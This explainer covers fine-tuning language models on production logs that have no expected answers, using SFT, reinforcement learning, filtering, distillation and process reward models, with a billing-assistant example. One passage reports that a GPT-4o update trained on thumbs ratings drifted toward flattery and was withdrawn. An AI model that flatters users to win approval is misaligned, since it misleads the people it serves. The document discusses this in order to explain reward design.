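# Fine-tuning language models on production data that has no expected answers

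## Production logs, expected answers and the two ways of updating a model

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model, already trained on a large body of general text, to a particular use. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that fine-tuning changes. The simplest form of fine-tuning needs examples that pair a request with an output somebody has accepted as correct. That output is the expected answer, also called a label, a reference or ground truth.

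The operator of a model in daily use can keep a production log, the stored record of real requests, the model's replies and whatever users did next. The log shows what people ask, in their own words and in the proportions in which they ask it, which a hand-written training set rarely does. But almost no entries come with an expected answer, so a developer who wants to improve the model from the log needs another signal. This can be expected answers that experts or other systems supply afterwards, judgements of the reasoning or the reply made without a reference answer, or the reactions of users. Any of these can be used to update the model's weights, but they are evidence of different things, and treating one as another causes a good deal of confusion.

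### What a log record holds

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has a list of standard field names called *Gen AI* that covers most of what a record can contain. It includes fields for the conversation's identifier, the system instructions, the messages sent to the model and the messages it returned, the model's name, the sampling temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) and the token counts. If the assistant uses tools, the record can also contain the arguments and result of each tool call. Other fields hold an evaluation score, a label such as "correct" or "fail", and an explanation. No field holds an expected answer, and the label "correct" records only an evaluator's verdict on the reply.

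Production logs may not even contain the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording the text of requests and replies opt-in and warns that it probably contains personal data. A company that kept the defaults would have settings and token counts but no text to train on. When the text is recorded, the user's next message is often the best clue to how they received a reply. That message is usually in the following record, inside the chat history that the application sends back to the model, so pairing a reply with the reaction to it requires joining records on the conversation identifier.

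Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, and whether the log contains it depends on who runs the model. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines can store every token, but customers of a hosted model get less. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get only a summary written by a different model, and on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 even that is off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide describes a similar policy and gives an example response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The log of such an exchange would contain the token count but none of the reasoning text. This seriously limits any method that scores reasoning steps, because a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

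In an invented but ordinary case, a company's billing-support assistant has answered 100,000 requests, and the log contains all of its replies but no expected answers. Users pressed thumbs up on 950 replies and thumbs down on 595, so about 1.5 per cent of the replies have a rating and 98,455 have none. In one record, a customer asks why her card shows two charges for March. The assistant replies that the second charge is a temporary authorisation that will disappear within five days. She leaves no rating, and her next message asks how to change the card on file. Whether the reply was right depends on the state of the payment system at that moment, which the record contains only if the assistant looked it up with a tool. Her next message is equally consistent with a correct reply and with a wrong one that she believed.

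### Two questions behind three labels

One common scheme sorts the options into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, the textbook division of machine learning, which IBM's *What is AI agent learning?* applies to AI agents. When the scheme is applied to production logs, "supervised" comes to mean training on expected outputs, "unsupervised" judging reasoning steps without references, and "reinforcement" learning from user feedback. Each category describes something developers do, but the scheme conflates where the training signal comes from with how that signal changes the weights.

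*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of feedback, which defines the reward (a number attached to a reply), from the optimiser, which determines how that number changes the model. This separation allows for combinations that none of the three labels covers.

| Method | Where the signal comes from | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|
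| Sample replies to a maths problem and reinforce those whose final answer matches the known one | Expected answers | Reinforcement learning |
| Train a step scorer on reasoning steps that people have marked right or wrong | Human labels on steps | Supervised training of the scorer; the assistant itself does not change yet |
| Keep the replies that got a thumbs up and fine-tune on them | User reactions | Supervised fine-tuning |
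| Reward whichever answer most of the model's own samples agree on | The model's own outputs | Reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning on known answers, the method used to train the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), involves no users. The scoring is automatic, but as Yang and colleagues point out, every new task still needs its own answer or test. The method therefore can't be used on the billing log until somebody supplies answers. The step scorer, or process reward model (PRM), can depend just as heavily on people. Its developers may need a human verdict on each line of reasoning, which takes more labelling than an ordinary expected answer. In that case the PRM is not "unsupervised", a term that fits only where nobody supplied expected answers or ratings for the signal.

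User feedback such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be used to train a model without reinforcement learning. Besides simple filtering, one method is KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single replies marked desirable or undesirable and needs no new replies from the model during training. Yang and colleagues list KTO among the methods that learn from a fixed collection of judgements.

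Specialists' vocabulary also mixes update rules with sources of signal to some extent. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture that accompanies a textbook on the subject, divides the training after a model's initial training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The first term names an update rule, the second a source of signal, and the third both. This does little harm among specialists, but it can lead somebody planning what to do with a log to overlook half of the available choices.

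*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats who wrote the training text as the most consequential distinction. Training is off-policy when the text comes from outside the current model (human demonstrations, another model's outputs, old traces) and on-policy when the current model has just written it. A production log starts out close to on-policy because the assistant wrote the replies. After the first round of updates, the same log records an older model's behavior, and the assistant may no longer make the mistakes in it.

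### Evaluating is not training

Scoring a model's replies does not change the model. If an AI grader, meaning a language model that judges replies, marked all 100,000 billing replies tonight, the assistant would answer tomorrow's customers the same way as before. The OpenTelemetry conventions reflect this by recording an evaluation result as a separate event that includes the reply's identifier. Scores can be used to update the model's weights in two ways. The first is to select training data. *Off the frontier API* (2026) describes this option for companies with an agent in production, which can grade the agent's traces and fine-tune on only the best ones. The second is to use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

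A company can use the same signal to evaluate a model and to train it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes both uses of thumbs ratings. Before a launch, OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their aggregate ratings, among other measures, to help decide whether to ship it. This evaluation doesn't change the model's weights. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI also used thumbs data as an additional reward in training, which changed the weights, partly towards flattery. The company withdrew the update within days. A model trained to earn good thumbs ratings will tend to score well on them, so the ratings become less useful as an independent check.

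### The supervised update

Both update rules treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution over replies $y$ to a request $x$. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with $\theta$ for the weights, is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each conditional on the request and on the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ requests $x_i$, each with a target reply $y_i$, and minimises the average negative log-probability of the targets, added up token by token:

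$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\,-\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

If the model gives the next target token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to make the target tokens more probable, and tokens the model did not expect have the most influence on the adjustment. The loss does not depend on whether the target is true, so the model learns a wrong refund rule in the data set as readily as a right one.

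Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant on its own 100,000 replies, unfiltered. If the assistant sampled them at temperature 1 with its present weights, those weights already minimise the expected loss, because no distribution predicts the replies better on average than the one that produced them. The training would teach it little beyond chance patterns in the sample. If the assistant sampled the replies at a lower temperature, they are less varied than the model's own distribution, and training on them makes its most probable replies more frequent, whether or not they are right. Any real improvement has to come from the developers correcting the targets or choosing which replies to keep.

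During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from the target's earlier tokens, but in deployment it continues from its own. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training data, where errors compound. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among SFT's main weaknesses, along with its heavy dependence on the quality of the demonstrations. However, SFT can teach a reply that the model would almost never have produced unaided.

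### The reinforcement update

Reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model write the replies. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

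The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's own replies, of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\right)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies, and it grows when the trained model assigns high probability to replies that were improbable under the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

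One can solve this objective exactly, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, goes through the algebra. Write both terms as one average over replies and divide by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0) - r/\beta$. Move the reward inside the logarithm as $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the result sum to one over all replies. What remains is a KL divergence between the policy and a fixed distribution, plus a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

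$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of each reply is its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the billing assistant answers the double-charge question with "temporary authorisation" 80 per cent of the time and offers to open a refund case the other 20 per cent, and the refund reply earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. The probability of the refund reply rises from 20 to about 40 per cent with $\beta = 1$, to 65 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$, and to nearly 100 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. It would rise by the same amounts if the refund reply were wrong and a mistaken grader had rewarded it. A proxy reward, one that stands in for the quality the developers want, therefore tilts the model towards whatever it measures.

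The formula also shows that a reply with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward. A reply with a starting chance of one in a million would, at $\beta = 0.1$, end at about 2 per cent, but training must sample it before rewarding it, which would take a million attempts on average. This is why Zhao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as mostly a redistribution among replies the model could already realistically sample, with exceptions where exploration or guidance is strong.

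The exact optimum is a target, and training approaches it in small steps along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads the expression as a product of two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes this reply more likely. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better the reply did than a baseline. The update makes the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. (Developers either deduct the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss as an extra term.) In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used variant, the baseline is the mean reward of a group of replies to the same request. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus that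 mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one reply out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.7 for the first and −0.6 for each of the rest. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

A production log usually holds one reply per request, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies only to the reply the user saw. Newly sampled replies have no ratings, so a developer who wants to use ratings to train on them must first train a model to predict those ratings. The update then relies on predicted ratings, which adds another proxy for what users want.

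The two rules are closely related. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that is zero unless the sampled reply matches the target word for word, and otherwise one divided by the probability the model gave it. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes the gradients of both families in one formula with four interchangeable parts. Filtering a log gives a concrete example of the connection. Fine-tuning on only the thumbed-up replies moves the model towards its starting distribution multiplied by the chance that each reply earns a thumbs up, which has the same form as the optimum above.

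The two methods still behave differently in practice. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models were trained on a visual navigation task with absolute directions (north, east) and tested with relative ones (left, right). Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while SFT cut it to 1.3 per cent. One explanation is that training on the model's own outputs favours solutions near the starting model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it. The navigation task had a reward that a program could check, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

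The same caution applies to current practice with the KL penalty. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models, drop it, and that in the TMax project a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Those recipes train largely on tasks with verifiable outcomes, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. A developer with 1,545 thumbs ratings has a weaker signal and probably more reason to keep the penalty.

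### What a signal might establish

Neither update rule specifies what the signal means, so whoever chooses the signal must decide that. It might show that a reply is correct, for example that the second charge really was a temporary authorisation. It might show that the reasoning is sound, with each written step following from the facts and the steps before it. It might also show that the model is consistent, giving the same answer when asked ten times, or that users approve of its replies. OpenAI lists correctness and user approval as separate considerations in choosing rewards, and the billing log shows how easily any of the four can hold without the others.

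The assistant can be right by luck if it guesses "temporary authorisation" because that is the usual explanation, without checking the account. It can reason correctly from last year's price list and quote the wrong fee. It can tell ten out of ten customers that the refund window is 30 days when the company has shortened it to 14. The model can assign high probability to such wrong answers, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating a model's certainty as its chance of being correct unless something outside the model has calibrated it. Customers may also give a thumbs up to the promise of a refund that the company will never pay, or a thumbs down to a correct refusal.

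## Supervised fine-tuning and where expected answers can come from

A production log doesn't show whether anyone accepted the assistant's replies as correct. A developer could still export 100,000 billing replies and use them as targets for supervised fine-tuning, because they follow real requests and have the right tone and format. But if the assistant had told 3,000 customers that the refund window was 30 days after the company shortened it to 14, the export would contain 3,000 examples of the wrong rule.

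### Why unfiltered replies teach nothing on average

Even an export without wrong rules in it would teach the assistant little if its present weights produced the replies at temperature 1, and one line of algebra proves this. During SFT, each logged reply pushes the weights in the direction that makes that reply more likely, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Averaged over the replies the model would write, the pushes cancel:

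$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity, so the probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of a sum that equals 1 whatever the weights are. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for a single next token.

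In the double-charge example, the assistant answers "temporary authorisation" 80 per cent of the time and offers a refund case 20 per cent of the time. Each "temporary authorisation" reply in the log raises that answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) by 0.2 units, and each refund reply lowers it by 0.8. Over 100 replies with this split, the increases and decreases both total 16 units, so they cancel out.

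This holds only on average and at the start of training. Once the weights have changed, the average update moves them back towards their starting values.

### When the log does not match the current model

SFT on a log sampled at a temperature below 1 moves the model towards its own most probable replies. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. If the two billing answers differ in a single token, a temperature of 0.5 turns the 80/20 split into 94/6, and SFT on that log pulls the model's probabilities towards 94/6.

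Surprisingly, a shift like this can help. Zhang and colleagues at Apple sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, using a changed temperature and excluding the least likely tokens. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-Instruct on these solutions without verifying them. Its first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent. The original model scored no higher than 43.5 per cent at any temperature they tried.

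The gain did not depend on correct programs. In a stress test, the researchers sampled at temperature 2 with no cut-off, and about 62 per cent of the samples contained no usable code. The model fine-tuned on them still reached 48.1 per cent. Their explanation is that training on the altered samples removes stray tokens at positions in a program where only one token makes sense, while preserving the alternatives where several approaches would work.

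Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got the opposite result with a smaller model. Training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered code solutions, sampled at temperature 0.8, made it worse on two LiveCodeBench test sets. Training a model on its own samples sharpens its distribution if they were drawn below temperature 1 and flattens it if they were drawn above 1. Zhang and colleagues typically sampled above 1, which may explain part of the disagreement, though the models and training recipes also differed.

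Neither result is likely to help much with the billing log. Trimming improbable tokens might reduce malformed tool calls, but it can't fix a wrong refund window of 30 days if "30" is the most probable token.

The cancellation also fails if a different model, $\mu$, wrote the replies. The average push is then $-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which moves the trained model towards $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the version of the assistant that the company replaced in June, SFT brings back that version's mistakes. If $\mu$ is a stronger model, SFT moves the assistant towards that model's better answers, but also towards its mistakes.

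### A filter is a reward of 0 or 1

Suppose now that a person or a program checks each reply and keeps only those that pass. Let $f(x,y)$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $c$ be the share of replies that pass. With averages over requests and the model's own replies, the mean push from the kept replies is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid f=1\right] = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f-c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

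The middle expression is the policy gradient with $f$ as the reward, scaled by $1/c$. Subtracting $c$ turns the reward into an advantage without changing the expression's value, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. So a step of SFT on filtered replies is a step of reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward. If the filter accepts every reply, or accepts replies at random, the expression is zero, so on average the model learns only from which replies the filter accepts. Ordinary SFT on expert answers also fits this scheme. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists human selection as the reward function for SFT.

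The training signal also becomes weak when nearly every reply passes the filter. Pushes from kept and discarded replies cancel on average, so if $c$ is the fraction kept, the average kept push is the average discarded push reversed and multiplied by $(1-c)/c$. If 92 per cent of the billing replies are right and the filter is perfect, that factor is about 0.09, so training on the correct replies would change the assistant slowly.

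The equivalence is exact only at the first step, while the trained model is still the one that wrote the samples. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that after this step, SFT on the kept samples maximises a lower bound on the trained model's expected reward. That reward equals the average, over the original model's samples, of $f$ times the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$. Since any positive number $z$ satisfies $z \geq 1+\log z$, replacing the ratio with $1+\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ gives the bound. The bound equals the expected reward when the two models are identical and loosens as they diverge. Developers who want to train further need fresh samples or a reweighting of the old ones, such as the one Qin and Springenberg propose.

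Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, tested how much the filter matters by changing it and keeping the rest of the training the same. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 reference projects to write complete small video games from one-paragraph briefs. In four game genres it had not trained on, 8.8 per cent of its attempts launched without errors. The researchers then sampled new games in the training genres, kept 67 that launched cleanly and retrained on those plus the references, which raised the rate to 13.6 per cent. Two more rounds raised it to 42.2 per cent. When they instead chose the 67 games with a lax check that had accepted 887 of 888 candidates, the rate was 8.6 per cent, no better than before.

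In a second experiment, on programming problems, they fixed the number of self-written training samples at 1,300 and varied the share that was correct. The gain in accuracy was nearly proportional to that share: 7.39 percentage points for a fully correct set, 3.59 for a half-correct set and 1.89 for a quarter-correct set. Hiding three quarters of the correct candidates from the filter's output made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the set, but letting in a quarter of wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. A company with 100,000 replies to choose from can therefore use a strict filter that throws away many good replies, and has much less reason to tolerate a lenient one.

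### Experts

The most direct way to get an expected answer is to ask an expert, who can write a reply from scratch or correct the logged one. Correcting is quicker, but the expert is more likely to miss a plausible error. At six minutes a reply, 500 replies take 50 hours and the whole billing log takes 10,000 hours. The expert also needs to see the account as it was when the customer asked, or the label for the double-charge question will be another guess.

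*Off the frontier API* describes labelling a data set by hand for a narrow task, extracting structured data from documents. The models fine-tuned on it beat GPT-4, but the labelling took weeks and the labels contained some mistakes. According to PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), the quality of human answers varies so much that the worst answers, rather than the best, limit the model. Zhou and colleagues measured proportional losses, which suggests a milder effect, at least when errors are scattered. But experts' errors are often systematic. An expert who misreads the refund policy will misread it in every label, and the model will learn that mistake thoroughly.

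### Later records

A company can find some answers in its own systems if it waits. Five days after the assistant promised that the second charge would disappear, the payment system shows whether it did. Refunds, chargebacks and reopened tickets can be used the same way. Collecting these labels takes engineering work to connect the log with other systems, and recent replies have no outcome yet.

When records of what happened after a reply are used as expected answers, the typical error is that they show something related to whether the reply was correct, but not the same. A manager may grant a refund as a goodwill gesture although the assistant was right to refuse it, and a ticket may stay closed because the customer gave up. The reply can also influence the record. If a customer doesn't apply for a refund because the assistant told her she wasn't entitled to one, the system shows no refund,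 which seems to confirm the reply.

The later record can also contain facts the assistant couldn't have known when it replied. Suppose the record shows that the second charge was a genuine duplicate. If a developer rewrites the logged reply to say so, nothing in the request supports the new target, and enough targets like that would teach the model to assert account details it hasn't looked up. A better target would have the assistant check the payment system first, but the later record doesn't supply that text. Delayed outcomes are therefore usually more useful for deciding which logged replies to keep than for writing new ones.

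### A stronger model

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers every request in the log, which can take only hours, and the company trains its own model (the student) on the answers. *Off the frontier API* gives the example of a developer who sends the teacher an invoice and stores the vendor, date and total it returns as the expected answer, without anyone checking the total. The student learns the teacher's errors too, and the post claims that it can approach the teacher's ability but never exceed it. That limit is too strict if the developer also grades the teacher's outputs and keeps only the good ones, because the grading adds information the teacher didn't supply.

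For the billing assistant, general ability probably matters less than access to the company's current policy. A teacher that doesn't have the policy in its prompt may well write "30 days" too, even if its prose is better.

Contracts also restrict this source. *Off the frontier API* notes that frontier providers' terms often prohibit distillation and that a company caught doing it could lose its access. These terms mostly target people building competing models, and whether a billing assistant counts as competing depends on the wording. The same question applies to a company's own log if its production assistant already runs on a provider's model, because the logged replies are also the provider's outputs.

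### Filtered samples

A developer can also send each logged request back to the model several times and keep the replies that pass a check, which is called rejection sampling. In a typical version, PyTorch describes generating about ten replies per request, using different training checkpoints, random seeds and system prompts for variety, and then picking the best with a ranking pipeline. The method is still in use, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes it among the standard ways of training on scored replies.

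Generating samples takes few resources compared with checking them. Besides false positives, the usual problem is that hard requests drop out of the training data. When Zhou and colleagues sampled eight programs for each of 1,500 problems, only 527 problems got a program that passed all its tests. The other 973 contributed nothing, and a model trained this way never sees a right answer to the requests it always gets wrong. Repeating the process helps somewhat. In the games experiment, the clean samples covered 48 of the 111 training briefs in the first round and 101 in the third, because the improved model could handle more of them. Someone else has to write the answers to the requests that remain.

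A model can also filter its own outputs. Lee and Liang had Qwen3-4B judge its own solutions with three kinds of check, each repeated, and kept only the solutions that passed every time. Training on these raised the model's coding score by 8.3 points, whereas training on the unfiltered solutions lowered it. The model could evidently recognise good solutions somewhat better than it could write them, but this may not hold for other models or problems. A model that gives the 30-day window in its answers will probably also approve it when checking them.

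### What a held-out set establishes

Once a company has expected answers, it should keep some out of training and use them for testing. If the assistant matches the expected answer on 180 of 200 held-out billing requests, it agrees with these labellers on about 90 per cent of similar requests, subject to sampling error.

The labels may be wrong. If the experts worked from last year's policy page, the outdated 30-day window appears in both the training answers and the held-out answers, and a model that learned the mistake scores higher than one that didn't. A test set can't expose an error it shares with the training data, but a second expert who works independently, using the current policy, might catch it.

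A good reply can usually be worded in more than one way. A word-for-word comparison would fail a reply that gives the right date in a different sentence, so it is fairer to compare the amount, the date and the action promised. A match then shows only that those details agree, not that the whole reply is good. In the games experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 42.2 per cent of the final model's attempts launched cleanly, but an AI judge that played no part in training found that only 14.4 per cent both launched and implemented the brief. Treating the launch rate as a success rate would therefore have overestimated the model about threefold. Both rates had roughly tripled or more since the start, so the training did help with the real task.

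New requests may also differ from old ones. A random split of the billing log puts near-identical questions about the same March outage in both training and test data, so the test score overstates how well the model handles new requests. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole genres. A company could hold out its most recent month or an entire product line, though even that would not test the model on a tariff the company introduces next January.

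### SFT alone or SFT followed by reinforcement learning

A developer with expected answers can train on them directly, use them to score the model's own replies, or do one after the other. The programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues cleanly compares SFT alone with SFT followed by filtered SFT, which amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. After SFT on 300 reference solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 20.4 per cent of 470 held-out problems at the first attempt. One round of training on its own fully correct programs raised this to an average of 25.5 per cent over eight training runs. Training on programs that passed at least half their tests, but not all, gave a gain of only 2.1 points.

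When the same researchers switched to GRPO, wrongly rejected replies began to harm training. Filtered SFT omits such a reply, whereas GRPO gives it a negative advantage and trains the model to avoid it. An overly strict labeller therefore does more damage under reinforcement learning than under SFT.

Whether SFT or reinforcement learning works better seems to depend a good deal on what the model has to learn. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs Reinforcement Learning*, an industry benchmark, Sarı trained a 14-billion-parameter model on credit decisions governed partly by a "VIP override" rule that the prompt never mentioned. SFT reached 88 per cent accuracy and GRPO 43, against 34 for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning can reward the hidden rule only when the model happens to act on it, while a labelled example always shows the right decision. But *RL-Struct* (2025) reports that GRPO clearly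 beat SFT at producing complex JSON, a structured data format, with 89.7 per cent structural accuracy. A base model already writes valid JSON some of the time, and a program can check it. A company's refund window looks more like the credit rule, so I expect SFT to teach it faster.

Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a post from August 2026, examines SFT followed by reinforcement learning in a controlled comparison of structured-output tasks of different difficulty, built on the public ABO data set. Its main finding is that headroom, the room for improvement left after SFT, is not enough by itself for reinforcement learning to help. This is consistent with how GRPO works, because a task has plenty of headroom when every sampled reply fails, but GRPO then produces no update. SFT can help here by getting the model to succeed occasionally.

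How much SFT should come first is less clear. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied SFT, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence to intermediate checkpoints. Reinforcement learning alone worked on very early checkpoints and often matched the two-stage sequence. Research by Hangzhan Jin and co-workers, listed by the Quebec AI institute Mila, found that reinforcement learning after SFT restored reasoning ability that SFT had damaged on unfamiliar tasks, but added no new ability. It failed to restore that ability when SFT had run for too short or too long a time. The billing company therefore has reason to save several checkpoints during SFT and test each on requests unlike the training data before starting reinforcement learning.

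A small number of labels can be enough. Muralidharan (2025), in *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*, gives 100 samples as the starting point for Microsoft's commercial service, but this is a vendor's figure and depends heavily on the grader.

### Which 500 replies to label

Suppose the billing company can pay for 500 expert labels. It could label 500 replies drawn at random from the 100,000, or 500 of the 595 that got a thumbs down. Assume, for illustration, that 8 per cent of all replies are wrong and that 60 per cent of those with a thumbs down are wrong.

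| | 500 random replies | 500 thumbed-down replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies the experts would find | about 40 | about 300 |
| Apparent accuracy of the assistant | about 92 per cent | about 40 per cent |
| Errors that nobody complained about | included in proportion | absent |

Complaints seem far better for training, because each wrong reply yields a correction and the model learns little from correct ones. But customers gave a thumbs down to only about 357 of the roughly 8,000 wrong replies in the log. The other 95 per cent include most of the errors that customers believed, such as the 30-day refund window. A company that labels only complaints couldn't tell how common those errors are or whether an update had reduced them.

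Training on complaints has another risk. In this example, 40 per cent of the thumbed-down replies were right, and many of those would be refusals that customers disliked. If the developers train only on the replies that the experts changed, the model is repeatedly trained to turn refusals into concessions, with no examples of a refusal that should stand. The training set should therefore include the correct refusals too.

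A sensible split would be 300 random replies for testing only and 200 complaints for training. The random replies should contain about 24 errors, which can guide further labelling even though the replies themselves stay out of the training set. Once an expert has seen one reply that quotes the 30-day window, a text search will find the other 2,999, but there is little point in correcting them all. When Zhou and colleagues added 67 exact copies of reference projects to their training set, the launch rate fell from 8.8 to 5.6 per cent, whereas eight new, clean projects raised it to 11.3. A few dozen corrected replies to differently worded questions would probably improve the assistant more than 3,000 near-copies.

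## Scoring reasoning steps without expected answers

Expert labels are expensive mainly because the expert has to find out what the right answer was. Checking the reasoning behind a reply is sometimes easier. If a billing assistant writes that a customer paid on 3 March, that today is 20 March and that 19 days have therefore passed, anyone can see the mistake without opening the customer's account. A process reward model (PRM) automates this check by scoring each written step. Once trained, it needs no expected answers, so a company could run it over an entire production log. However, most PRMs needed expected answers during training, and a reply can still be wrong even if its steps score highly.

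### What makes a step good

A PRM needs the reasoning split into steps before it can score them. Many systems split the text at every blank line. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this separates the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation that follows, leaving a judge little to evaluate in either step. The researchers had a language model regroup such fragments into chunks that each serve one purpose, and then fine-tuned the reasoning model to mark its own chunks as it writes.

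People also use "good step" in two senses. A step can be valid, which means it follows from the request, the known facts and the earlier steps, or promising, which means a correct final answer is likely from that point on. Suppose a customer asks why she has two charges of 30 dollars. If the assistant writes that the charges add up to 60 dollars, the step is valid but doesn't help explain why there are two. If it writes "the second charge must be an authorisation, so its status should be pending", it is making an unsupported guess about the charge, but the guess leads it to look up the status, which settles the question.

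In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train their scorer to judge validity. They look only for the first error in a chain of reasoning, because it is unclear what "correct" means for the steps after it. If the assistant misreads a date in its second step, a correct subtraction in the third still gives the wrong number of days.

### Labels from annotators and from known answers

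Early work relied on human annotators, who judged each step of solutions to mathematics problems for PRM800K, a data set that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. Xiong and colleagues recount that a process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels was much better at picking the best of several solutions than a scorer trained only on final outcomes.

Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues, replaced the annotators with sampling. From the end of a given step, the model finishes the solution many times, and the developers count how many of these completions (called rollouts) reach the known final answer. For a request $x$, steps $a_1,\dots,a_i$ and $M$ completions, the estimate is

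$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r\left(x,\,a_{1:i},\,\text{completion}_m\right)$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The simplest rule labels a step good if at least one completion succeeds.

This measures how promising a step is, and the resulting labels can differ a good deal from whether the step is valid. With 16 completions per step, for example, a wrong step from which the model still recovers 10 per cent of the time has a probability of $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81 per cent, of getting at least one correct completion and therefore a "good" label. A valid step in a hard problem, from which the model succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, gets a "bad" label about 72 per cent of the time. The estimate $\hat{Q}_i$ is unbiased, but the label depends heavily on how capable the model is.

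Xiong and colleagues point out that the simple rule also ignores progress. It gives the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 per cent and to one that lowers it from 60 to 55. One alternative they tried labels a step good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold.

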